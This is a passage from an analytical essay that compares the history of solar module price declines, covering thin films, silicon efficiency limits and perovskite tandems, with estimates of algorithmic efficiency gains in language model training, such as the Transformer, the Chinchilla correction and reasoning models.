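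Disagreement over whether these designs are separate technologies comes mostly from describing them at different levels. For an engineer who designs rear contacts, one solution has replaced another twice, and each had its own efficiency limit. As whole cells, the designs overlap too much to be separate technologies. Standard PERC cells still have a small aluminium back-surface field at each contact, and the back-contact modules that ITRPV rates at 24.1 percent use TOPCon layers. Only heterojunction cells differ at all in their working principle, because their junction lies between two forms of silicon, and they never became the standard product.

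It is therefore reasonable to call the history of silicon efficiency a stack of small S-curves. But even if each cell design counts as a paradigm, the price record doesn't show that long trends depend on new paradigms, because the new designs account for so little of the price decline.

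## Thin-film rivals, physical limits and tandem cells

Every cell design that took over the market was made from a silicon wafer, but for decades many engineers expected the wafer to disappear. Crystalline silicon absorbs light weakly, so a wafer has to be about a tenth of a millimetre thick to catch most of it. Some other semiconductors absorb as much in a film one to three micrometres thick. A manufacturer can deposit such a film onto a sheet of glass and cut it into connected cells with a laser, without ingots, saws or soldering. If one of these films had replaced the wafer, it would have been a paradigm switch by almost any definition, with a new material, new factories and mostly new firms.

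### The case for thin films

Amorphous silicon came first, and RCA's laboratories reported a cell in 1976. It powered pocket calculators in the 1980s, which was the main reason thin films had around 30 percent of the solar market late in that decade. It did less well outdoors because sunlight creates defects in the film. A cell typically lost 10 to 30 percent of its efficiency in the first months, and most modules ended up at 6 to 8 percent efficiency.

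The other two films were compounds. Copper indium gallium selenide, or CIGS, reached much higher efficiencies in the laboratory, but manufacturers struggled to keep four elements in the right proportions across a large sheet. Cadmium telluride has only two elements, which combine readily in equal amounts when the vapour condenses on hot glass, so it was much easier to make in volume.

Thin films save silicon but pay for it in efficiency, and a less efficient panel needs more glass, framing and factory time per watt. Suppose a film removes the whole cost of silicon and leaves all other costs per square metre unchanged. If silicon makes up a share s of the cost of a wafer-based module, the film breaks even when its efficiency is (1 − s) times that of the wafer-based module. The cost figures of Kavlak and colleagues give s for three dates, and a 2026 industry estimate puts it at about 10 percent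 today:

| Year | Silicon's share of module cost | Efficiency of silicon modules | Efficiency a film needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 37% | 8% | 5.0% |
| 2001 | 14% | 13% | 11.2% |
| 2012 | 13% | 15.2% | 13.2% |
| 2026 | about 10% | 23.5% | about 21% |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to thin films because it leaves out what they save by not growing and sawing crystals, but it also leaves out the extra land and mounting that an inefficient panel needs. The trend is clear either way. A fairly poor film could have beaten the wafer in 1980, but films had to keep improving to compete as silicon modules became more efficient and used less silicon.

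### The polysilicon shortage

Thin-film makers had their best chance between about 2005 and 2008. German subsidies had pushed demand for panels past what the chip industry's rejected silicon could supply, and a new polysilicon plant took two or three years to build. The spot price of polysilicon rose from about $30 per kilogram to more than $400 in 2008. Modules then used roughly 8 grams per watt, so a manufacturer buying at the peak would have spent over $3 per watt on silicon alone, while a finished module sold for about $3.30 per watt in nominal dollars. Most silicon was sold under long-term contracts at much lower prices, but the shortage still made panels without wafers look very attractive.

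Investors put billions of dollars into thin films. The American firm First Solar, which makes cadmium telluride modules, brought its manufacturing cost below a dollar per watt at the end of 2008. In 2009 it was the world's largest panel maker, and thin films had about a sixth of the market. Applied Materials, a supplier of chip-making equipment, sold complete factories for amorphous silicon. The US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, which made CIGS cells in glass tubes.

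High prices during the shortage also financed many new polysilicon plants, which ended it. By 2012 polysilicon had fallen to about $26 per kilogram. Applied Materials had stopped selling its amorphous silicon factories in 2010, and Solyndra had gone bankrupt in 2011. First Solar could still make modules for around 70 cents per watt, less than most silicon firms could. But its modules were just under 13 percent efficient, and silicon modules were selling for about 80 cents per watt.

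Silicon's advantage came partly from the size of its industry. Silicon firms could buy standard equipment from competing suppliers, and an improvement at one supplier soon reached the whole industry. Most thin-film firms had to develop their own machines and recover the cost from much smaller sales. Silicon's success is therefore weak evidence that it was an inherently better material, and cadmium telluride might have done as well or better with the same investment. But the history still counts against the claim that a long trend needs a successor technology, because the price resumed its fall after the most plausible successors had failed.

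A defender of stacked S-curves can reply that silicon had not matured by 2008, so the theory didn't predict a takeover yet. That is fair, but it shows how hard the theory is to apply in advance. An observer could hardly have expected stronger signs of a switch than a price that had been flat for four years and well-funded rivals that were growing fast.

Thin films had about 2 percent of the market in 2025, nearly all of it First Solar's cadmium telluride. That is about 14 gigawatts, more than four times all the modules the industry had shipped by the end of 2003. First Solar's process turns a sheet of glass into a finished module in a few hours, and the modules lose less output in hot weather than silicon ones. Trade policy probably matters more than either advantage. American tariffs keep out many Asian silicon panels, and since 2022 the government has paid a tax credit for each panel made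 in the country. At about 19 percent efficiency, cadmium telluride falls short of the break-even figure in the table, so it would probably have a harder time in an open market.

Manufacturers of cadmium telluride panels would run short of tellurium, a by-product of copper refining, if they tried to supply the whole solar market. A three-micrometre film contains about 9 grams of tellurium per square metre, or roughly 50 tonnes per gigawatt. Supplying the whole 2025 market would take about 35,000 tonnes a year, and the world refines less than about 1,000.

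### The limit for a single junction

In 1961 William Shockley and Hans Queisser calculated the highest efficiency that a solar cell with one junction can reach. Every semiconductor has a band gap, the minimum energy needed to free an electron. Photons with less energy than this pass through unused, while those with more still free only one electron each and the excess becomes heat. A wider gap wastes less energy as heat but lets more light through. The best compromise gives an efficiency of 33.7 percent, the Shockley–Queisser limit.

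Silicon's band gap, 1.12 electronvolts, is a little narrower than the ideal. Of the 100 milliwatts that fall on a square centimetre in the standard test, about a fifth passes through and nearly a third turns to heat, which leaves about 48. A perfect silicon cell would turn this into a current of about 43.3 milliamps. At 1.12 volts, that current would deliver the full 48 milliwatts, but the voltage can't exceed about 0.76 because some electrons always fall back into holes. In silicon they mostly do so by passing their energy to another electron, which happens however pure the crystal is. At 0.76 volts, the same current would deliver 33 milliwatts. But a cell can't produce its highest current and highest voltage at the same time, so it can supply at most about 89 percent of that, or 29.4 milliwatts, which puts the efficiency limit for a silicon cell at about 29.4 percent.

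The best silicon cells are already close to the theoretical efficiency limit. Casey (2026), in *LONGi unveils HIBC solar cell with 28.29% conversion efficiency*, reports that a back-contact cell from LONGi reached 28.29 percent in September 2026, the company's third record of the year. PV Tech, which published the report, calls it a company record, while Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, calls it a world record. A Chinese news report, 日照新闻网's *28.29%！隆基晶硅电池效率再破世界纪录* (2026), puts the result at 96.2 percent of the theoretical limit.

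Complete modules have more room to improve. In April LONGi (2026) announced a silicon module with a record efficiency of 26.4 percent. According to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026), the efficiency of commercial modules rose from about 17 percent to just under 25 percent in ten years. Mainstream modules are at about 23.5 percent. ITRPV expects the efficiency of mass-produced cells to level off at a practical limit of about 27 percent.

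Reaching this limit would have little effect on the price trend. At the same cost per square metre, a module with 29.4 percent efficiency would be only 20 percent cheaper per watt than today's mainstream modules. At the long-run learning rate, one doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by more than that. Most of any future decline therefore has to come from making each square metre more cheaply.

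### Materials as a price floor

A square metre of panel can't cost less than the materials in it. This hardly mattered when labour and equipment were expensive, but they have become so cheap that materials now make up much of the cost. PV Tech's *What is dictating solar module price increases?* cites a cost breakdown by the consultancy Intertek CEA for a standard Chinese TOPCon module, in which silver paste is the largest component and polysilicon is about 10 percent of the total. Polysilicon has no substitute in a silicon module. Glass and aluminium are the main costs of assembly, but their prices are steadier, and steel can replace aluminium in some frames.

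If the cost of one material stays fixed, a module's experience curve flattens even when all its other costs keep falling at the same rate. Suppose the silver in a module always costs 2.5 cents per watt, as it did in June 2026, and the other 6.5 cents of a 9-cent module fall by 26 percent with every doubling of production. The whole price then falls by 19 percent in the first doubling and only 13 percent in the fourth. After four doublings a watt costs about 4.4 cents, more than half of it for silver, compared with 2.7 cents if the cost of silver had also fallen by 26 percent each time.

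Engineers work to reduce the amount of material in solar modules. Silicon became a smaller part of the cost partly because modules used less and less of it, even though no one found a replacement. Manufacturers are also reducing the silver in each cell. Copper is the obvious substitute, but it conducts less well and can corrode and damage the cell, especially in humid conditions. Most ways of replacing silver are therefore not yet in mass production.

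The amount of glass may be harder to reduce. Many modules now have a two-millimetre pane on each side, which together weigh about 10 kilograms per square metre, or over 40 grams per watt. Glass is cheap, but the panes can only be made so thin because a panel has to survive hail and wind for decades.

### The example of coal power

Coal-fired electricity had a long decline in cost that did end. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010), in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, reconstructed its cost in the United States from 1882 to 2006. Between 1902 and 1970 it fell by 90 percent, from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour to 3 in 2006 dollars. Their equation for the fuel part of the cost resembles the one for modules:

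fuel cost = (price of coal + transport) / (energy content of coal × plant efficiency)

The earliest coal plants turned less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity. By the 1960s the average was about a third, and this improvement accounts for 55 percent of the cost decline from 1902 to 1970. Running plants for more hours of the year accounts for another 26 percent. The price of coal rose slightly, so it did not contribute to the decline.

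Average efficiency then stopped improving, partly because hotter and higher-pressure steam brought rapidly diminishing returns. The cost of fuel now depended mainly on the price of coal, which behaves like a random walk with no long-term trend. When coal prices jumped in the 1970s, there were no efficiency gains to offset the increase. Between 1968 and 1978, coal alone raised the cost of generation by 64 percent, about half of the total increase.

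Coal prices did not end the decline by themselves. From 1970 to 2006 the cost of electricity rose by 57 percent, and 87.5 percent of that rise came from plants that were more expensive to build, partly because new laws required pollution controls. Coal prices were slightly lower at the end of the period than at the beginning. The main argument for a commodity floor, made by McNerney and colleagues, is that even if construction had kept getting cheaper, the total cost would eventually have levelled off near the cost of fuel.

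Solar modules are in a better position to keep getting cheaper than coal plants were. A coal plant burns fuel for every kilowatt-hour it generates, and it can't reduce that amount unless its efficiency improves. A module needs its silver and glass only once, and manufacturers can use less of them without raising its efficiency. McNerney and colleagues also note that most of the cost of purified silicon is in the processing, so its price can fall as the processing improves. But solar's decline could still end as coal's did. The cost of coal-fired electricity halved more than three times over seven decades, which looked like a dependable trend, then stopped falling when the largest source of savings ran out and new requirements arrived.

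### How a tandem passes the limit

A tandem cell has two junctions, each suited to a different part of the spectrum. The top cell has a wide band gap and absorbs the more energetic visible light, while red and infrared light passes through to a silicon cell below. The two cells are usually connected in series, so the same current flows through both and their voltages add. Splitting the light between them halves the current to about 21 milliamps per square centimetre but raises the voltage from about 0.75 to 2 volts. The gain comes from the energetic light, which would lose much more of its energy as heat in silicon alone.

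The favoured material for the top cell is a perovskite, from a family of crystals that usually contain lead and either iodine or bromine, or both. Manufacturers can deposit it as a film less than a micrometre thick and adjust its band gap by changing the ratio of bromine to iodine. LONGi (2026) announced in July a perovskite–silicon cell with an efficiency of 35.5 percent, which is above the limit for any single-junction cell. LONGi gives the theoretical limit for such tandems as 43 percent. Larger devices are less efficient. PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* lists 34.3 percent for a cell of 261 square centimetres and 31.4 percent for the better of two modules.

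| Device | Silicon alone | Perovskite–silicon tandem |
|---|---|---|
| Best module | 26.4% | 31.4% |
| Best cell | 28.29% | 35.5% |
| Theoretical limit | about 29.4% | 43% |

Durability is the main obstacle. Moisture and heat damage perovskites, and light can make the iodine and bromine separate into different regions, which lowers the voltage. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes an additive that slows this separation and a cell using it that kept 90 percent of its efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. That cell had an organic bottom layer instead of silicon, but its perovskite top layer faces the same problem. If the test light was about as strong as full sun, 625 hours corresponds to less than five months of use at a productive site, where a panel receives the equivalent of about 1,650 hours of full sun a year. Silicon panels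 commonly have 25-year warranties.

The best tandem module would lose its advantage over the best silicon module if its efficiency fell by 16 percent. It could also become worse than silicon alone, because when the two cells are wired in series, a failing top cell limits the current from the healthy silicon cell beneath it.

### Tandems on the market

Tandems had begun to reach customers by 2026, though in very small numbers. *Trina Solar secures commercial order for tandem perovskite solar PV modules* (Ojha, 2026) reports an order from New Zealand in June. In July, the manufacturer Qcells obtained the first UL and IEC certificates for the technology, according to *Qcells secures ‘first’ UL, IEC certifications for perovskite tandem tech* (Norman, 2026). Buyers usually require these standard safety and quality certificates, but the certificates do not establish that a panel will last for decades.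 In September, the American firm Caelux agreed with GREW Solar of India to commercialise 4 gigawatts of tandem modules over five years (Ojha, 2026, *Caelux signs 4GW hybrid-tandem module deal with India’s GREW*). Even if all of these modules are built, they will amount to about 0.1 percent of the present market each year.

The Chinese government seems to take the technology seriously. Its draft rules from October would stop firms from exporting some methods for making high-efficiency perovskite and tandem cells (Shaw, 2026, *China proposes ban on exports of perovskite, tandem solar manufacturing technology*).

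Forecasts of when tandem cells will enter mass production are unreliable. ITRPV's summary gives a date of around 2027, but its chapter on cells has tandems entering the market after 2028 and reaching just over 17 percent of it in 2036. It also notes that earlier forecasts of the starting date have been poor. For 2028 it expects tandem modules to be about 27.4 percent efficient. That is 39 watts per square metre more than a mainstream panel, worth about $3.50 at 9 cents per watt. The perovskite layer and everything that goes with it must cost less than this per square metre to lower the price per watt, although some customers will pay more to save space and mounting.

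### A new paradigm or another layer

The tandem can reasonably be called a paradigm switch. It adds a second light-absorbing material and passes a limit that no refinement of a silicon cell could pass. This is a substantial change by Dosi's definition, which is based on scientific principles and materials. But the tandem keeps the silicon wafer, and ITRPV projects that tandem factories can build on TOPCon and heterojunction production lines. Factory managers may therefore see a tandem as a familiar cell with an added coating.

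If the tandem counts as just another layer, the silicon trend can continue without a switch, but it becomes a less impressive counterexample. Counting every successful addition as part of silicon technology makes the claim of a trend within one technology impossible to refute, and defenders of stacked S-curves do the same for their view when they call every new cell design a paradigm. Counting the tandem as a switch is more rigorous. The price still halved about ten times before that switch, so the counterexample holds for the past fifty years. However, it no longer supports the idea that module efficiency can keep rising within one technology, because silicon is close to its efficiency ceiling and a successor with a higher one is on its way.

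The classification matters less for price. If tandem modules with an efficiency of 31.4 percent cost no more per square metre than today's panels, the price per watt would fall by a quarter, about as much as it falls with one doubling of cumulative production. A tandem of two perovskite films, with no silicon, would be a much clearer switch of technology. ITRPV forecasts that such cells will have about 11 percent of the tandem market by 2035, or roughly 2 percent of all modules, the same share thin films have now.

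## How much of deep learning's efficiency gain came from a few large changes

By most estimates, the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality has fallen faster than the price of solar modules. Researchers have broken this decline down by cause, much as they did for module prices. They disagree about how large the decline is, but in the most detailed reconstruction, a single change of architecture accounts for most of it.

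### Training compute and compute-equivalent gains

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that predicts each word or part of a word in a text, called a token, from the tokens before it. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions on a large amount of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six per parameter for each token. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

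Before 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text one token at a time and overwrites part of a fixed-size memory at each step. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaces this memory with attention layers, which compare each token directly with the earlier ones and weight them by their relevance to the prediction. During training, it can also process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. The Transformer replaced the basic architecture of language models, so it counts as a paradigm switch by the standard that PERC and TOPCon cells did not meet.

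The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss. A method that halves the compute has a gain of 2. Some methods have the same gain at any scale, but the gain of a scale-dependent method grows with the size of the training run, so such a method may save little compute in a small experiment and a great deal in a large one.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

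The best-known estimate of the total gain comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which the loss depends on a model's size, its training data and its date:

loss = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. The two exponential terms make a year of better methods equivalent to multiplying N and D by fixed amounts. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of roughly 5 to 14 months.

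At this rate, efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The compute used in training grew about a millionfold over the same years, so better methods supplied about 42 percent of the combined growth on a log scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer improved efficiency 7.2-fold, which is about 20 percent of the 22,000-fold gain on a log scale, so most of that gain would have come from other changes.

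They were cautious about the total. No model in their data showed a 22,000-fold saving, or even a 10,000-fold one, over an older model, and they warned that gains might depend on scale. They also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β changed over time, which would let gains vary with scale. These fitted almost as well as the main formula, so they could hardly tell from the data whether progress was steady at every scale or mainly helped large models.

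Another problem is that the formula assumes all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the formula attributes some of the gain from methods to data and understates progress. If they use less data, it overstates progress. In one simulation where true progress was 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

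Whitfill does not claim to know the direction of the bias. But controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. If the bias accounted for the whole difference, Ho and colleagues would have overstated the growth rate by a factor of about nine, and the total gain over nine years would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold. This is an extreme reading, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, including the small size of most models in the 2024 data.

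Newer estimates have not settled the question. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, and that developers' private methods can make one model up to 61 times more efficient than another. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the literature in a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and found estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, had too little data to examine scale dependence. Too many things changed together in past models to separate their effects, so a better approach is to train old and new designs side by side.

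### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with ablations, experiments in which researchers replace one component of a system with an older version and measure how much worse the system performs. Their baseline was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by present standards. For each older component, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, a level that every version could reach.

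| Component | Newer version | Older version | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of signals between layers | before each layer | after each layer | 1.87 |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | AdamW | SGD | 1.67 |
| Encoding of word order | rotary | sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Response curve of the network's units | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Schedule for the size of the adjustments | cosine decay | earlier schedules | less than 1.05 |

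These gains are smaller than the papers that introduced the components tend to report, and they don't multiply when the components are combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer that used older versions of four components: the rescaling, the word-order encoding, the response curve and the schedule. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was only 1.33.

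They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would perform worse there than in a Model T because the rest of the car was not designed for it, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are. The same problem affects any attempt to add up the benefits of small improvements as reported in the papers that introduced them.

A mixture-of-experts model divides part of its network into many sections and uses only a few for each token, so it can have more parameters without a matching increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also include the efficiency gain from this design, which they estimate from other studies at a factor of about 2. Combined with the factor of 1.33 from the ablations, this gives about 2.6 for all the changes they treat as scale-invariant, meaning equally helpful at any scale.

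### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next compared whole architectures by training LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes on the same web text. The Transformers had from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The researchers searched for good learning rates (the size of the adjustments in training) separately for each architecture. They removed dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, because their LSTMs did better without it, and they found that adding a second layer made the LSTMs worse. These checks matter because a badly tuned LSTM would make the Transformer look better than it is.

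For each architecture, they then fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute C:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the refinements between them give roughly the same efficiency gain at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

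At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At a loss of 4.4, the fitted curves put the gap at about 25. For the retro Transformer, setting its curve equal to the LSTM's gives:

gain over the LSTM ≈ C^0.33 / 13,000

Here C is the Transformer's compute, and 0.33 is 0.089/0.067 − 1. Every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Gundlach and colleagues use a compute budget of about 10²² operations for a leading model in 2023, and at that budget the formula gives a gain of about 1,300.

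Other research gives this result mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. But they cite another study, comparing translation-style architectures, some of them part LSTM, that found little difference in how the models improved with more data.

### The Chinchilla correction

The Transformer itself does not account for all of that 1,300, because for several years developers divided their compute badly between model size and training data. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that put most of any increase in compute into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The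 correction is named after Chinchilla, the model they used to demonstrate it.

Later studies traced Kaplan's error to experiments on small models, an incomplete count of their parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The error was not obvious at the time because the two rules give nearly the same results at around 10²⁰ operations and differ widely only in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues used Hoffmann's formula for the loss to calculate how much compute the mistake wasted, without training new models. With 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 40 billion parameters trained on about 40 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's formula gives about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens. Hoffmann's split would reach the same loss with less than a third of the operations. At the exact compute budget they use for 2023, the gain is a factor of 3.7, and at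 their 2025 budget it is almost 10. The 2023 figure is within the range of 1.75 to 4 that Ho and colleagues had calculated for earlier models.

The Chinchilla correction produced a large efficiency gain by changing the ratio of model size to training data. It kept the Transformer architecture, so it was not a paradigm switch. It is also hard to count as an invention, because part of the gain came from removing waste that an earlier recommendation had caused.

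### The reconstructed total

Dividing 1,300 by the Chinchilla gain leaves 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers as developers first scaled them. In the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the full account for 2023 is:

| Change | Gain | Halvings of compute | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
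| Total | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, measured in logarithms. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain from the Transformer about 50 times as large as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, mainly because they calculate it at 2023 levels of compute, and the 2024 formula left little room for the gain to grow with scale.

The Transformer itself combined several components, though. Attention had been used with recurrent networks since 2014, and some of the other parts came from image recognition. Dividing the 352 among these parts would make the history look more gradual, but this would be difficult because, as the retro Transformer shows, components that work well together can't be valued separately.

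The 352 figure also compares the Transformer with an LSTM that nobody built, which would have needed more than 10²⁵ operations to match a well-proportioned Transformer of 2023. Without the Transformer, researchers would probably have improved the LSTM or found another replacement long before using that much compute. The figure therefore overstates how much efficiency the field would have lost.

### Progress measured against a moving or a fixed reference

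Scale dependence makes it hard to say how fast methods are improving. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use the same methods every year but more compute. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, because larger runs benefit more from the Transformer. But they are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so by that measure their growth rate is zero.

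Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the estimate of halving every eight months is mostly this effect, with one switch counted repeatedly as compute grows. A commenter on the post objects that Ho and colleagues' data include models of similar compute from different years, which should show whether methods improved at a fixed scale. The objection is right in principle, but compute and date rose together so closely in the data that the fit can't separate their effects well. Ho accepts in a 2026 review that much of the measured progress could have come from scaling up a few innovations.

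Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Using the larger figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it estimates a 155-fold gain by 2025 rather than a 21,400-fold one. Nearly all of the smaller gain would still have come from the Transformer. Larger runs also make such changes easier to discover, because at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

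Economists who model AI progress usually multiply the quality of algorithms by the amount of compute, which assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that this is wrong, and offers an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. In this model, once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't help until compute catches up. "Conclusively" seems too strong for a result from such small models, but the usual assumption clearly fails for the Chinchilla correction, because the correction's value depends on the size of the training run.

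### How reliable the reconstruction is

The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, so applying the results to 2023 means extending the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Ho calls this extrapolation heroic. The curves fit the experiments closely, but they could still bend beyond the measured range.

Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and found that the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. If the other gains stay the same, the Transformer's log share varies much less, from about 63 to 78 percent. Changing the exponents without fixing any measured point gives totals from 17 to 2.16 million, but that test is less informative because the altered curves no longer match the experiments.

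To leave out the extrapolation, suppose the gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer had stopped growing at 25, near the end of the measured range. With the Chinchilla and mixture-of-experts gains unchanged, the total would be only about 50, and the Transformer's share would fall to about 42 percent, though it would still be the largest single change. The claim that the Transformer supplied nearly three quarters of the gain therefore depends on its advantage continuing to grow well beyond the sizes tested in these experiments.

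Tuning could matter as much as the extrapolation. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less on LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. They also left out LSTM variants developed after 2018. An earlier version of the paper put the total for 2023 at 6,930, about twice the current figure. On the other hand, operation counts don't reflect how well a design uses its chips. An LSTM has to read tokens in order, so the Transformer's advantage in time and money is probably larger than its advantage in operations.

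The reconstructed gain is about 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, could explain some of the gap, as could many small changes they left out. Even if small changes explained all of it, the Transformer would still account for about 59 percent of the larger total and the Chinchilla correction for another 13 percent. But Ho and colleagues' estimate is so uncertain that the gap may not be real.

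The gain of 2 attributed to mixture-of-experts models may instead be too low. Forethought cites two studies in which their advantage over dense models grows with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² operations in one and 20 at 10²⁰ in the other. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total gain to about 11,800, with mixture-of-experts models contributing about a fifth of it on a logarithmic scale. That would make them a third large change and leave an even smaller share of the total to scale-invariant refinements. However, some of this benefit comes from recent ways of scaling these models, so it may not belong in an account that ends in 2023.

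A commenter on Byrnes's post lists many techniques that came after that end date, including Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that the commenter credits with an efficiency gain of about 2x. A reply on behalf of the paper explains that the study covers only the period of Ho and colleagues' estimate, up to the first half of 2023. The study therefore can't show whether progress since then has come from small changes or large ones.

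### Reasoning models as another large step

The clearest candidate for a large change after 2023 is the reasoning model. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Developers start with an ordinary language model and train it further on problems with checkable answers, rewarding it when it gets them right. The model learns to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute (the compute spent on learning to predict text) would have given the same improvement. They fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's models to their scores on a test, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, probably the model o1 was built on, would have needed to match o1's score. On a set of difficult science questions, it would have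 needed about nine times as much as it actually used. Across several tests and pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

A gain of 10 is 3.3 halvings, more than the Chinchilla correction and all the scale-invariant changes in the reconstruction combined, though the comparison is not direct because this gain was measured in test scores and the others in loss. Ho and Berg thought it plausible that reasoning was a larger step than the Transformer on the tests they examined. This fits the older estimate of 7.2 for the Transformer but not the newer one of 352.

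Some of the gain also shifts computation from training to use. In the Anthropic models, about half of the gain came from the extra training and half from letting the model reason for longer, which increased its output 10 to 20 times. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and other work that is easy to check, and about a tenth of the tests showed essentially no improvement.

Ho and Berg call reasoning "more of a general paradigm shift" than earlier improvements to finished models. Reasoning changed what developers train models to do, but the models are still Transformers, so it is closer to adding a stage of production than to replacing the architecture. Its value may also depend on scale. Forethought suspects that this kind of training works poorly on small models, because a model must solve some problems by itself before there are any successes to reward. If so, an estimate of the gain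 based on the first reasoning models may be too low for the larger ones that followed.

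## Small gains in AI: data, engineering and training recipes

Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction leaves out better data and most engineering. People who build language models tend to describe progress as more gradual. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes progress in terms of "compute multipliers", which are compute-equivalent gains measured in money. He writes that every leading company frequently finds small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes finds one of about 2x, and very occasionally finds one of about 10x.

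This doesn't settle whether small improvements matter more than large ones. It takes between 12 and 13 improvements of 1.2x to compound to 10x, so a company that found one 10x improvement for every dozen of 1.2x would gain about as much from each kind. Amodei doesn't say how often each occurs. He guesses that together they add up to about 4x a year, and he counts the move to reasoning models separately, as a change of paradigm.

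### Old and new recipes, old and new data

In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment on the website of the Dwarkesh Podcast that separates the effect of data from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe (an architecture with its training settings) and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest collection contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The makers of the newest searched far more of the web and trained a classifier to select the text that most improves a model.

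Patel and Han compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests that are mostly multiple choice, because loss depends on the text and would not have been a fair measure. With 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget they tried, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Those factors equal 3.6 and 1.9 halvings of compute, so about two thirds of the gain came from data.

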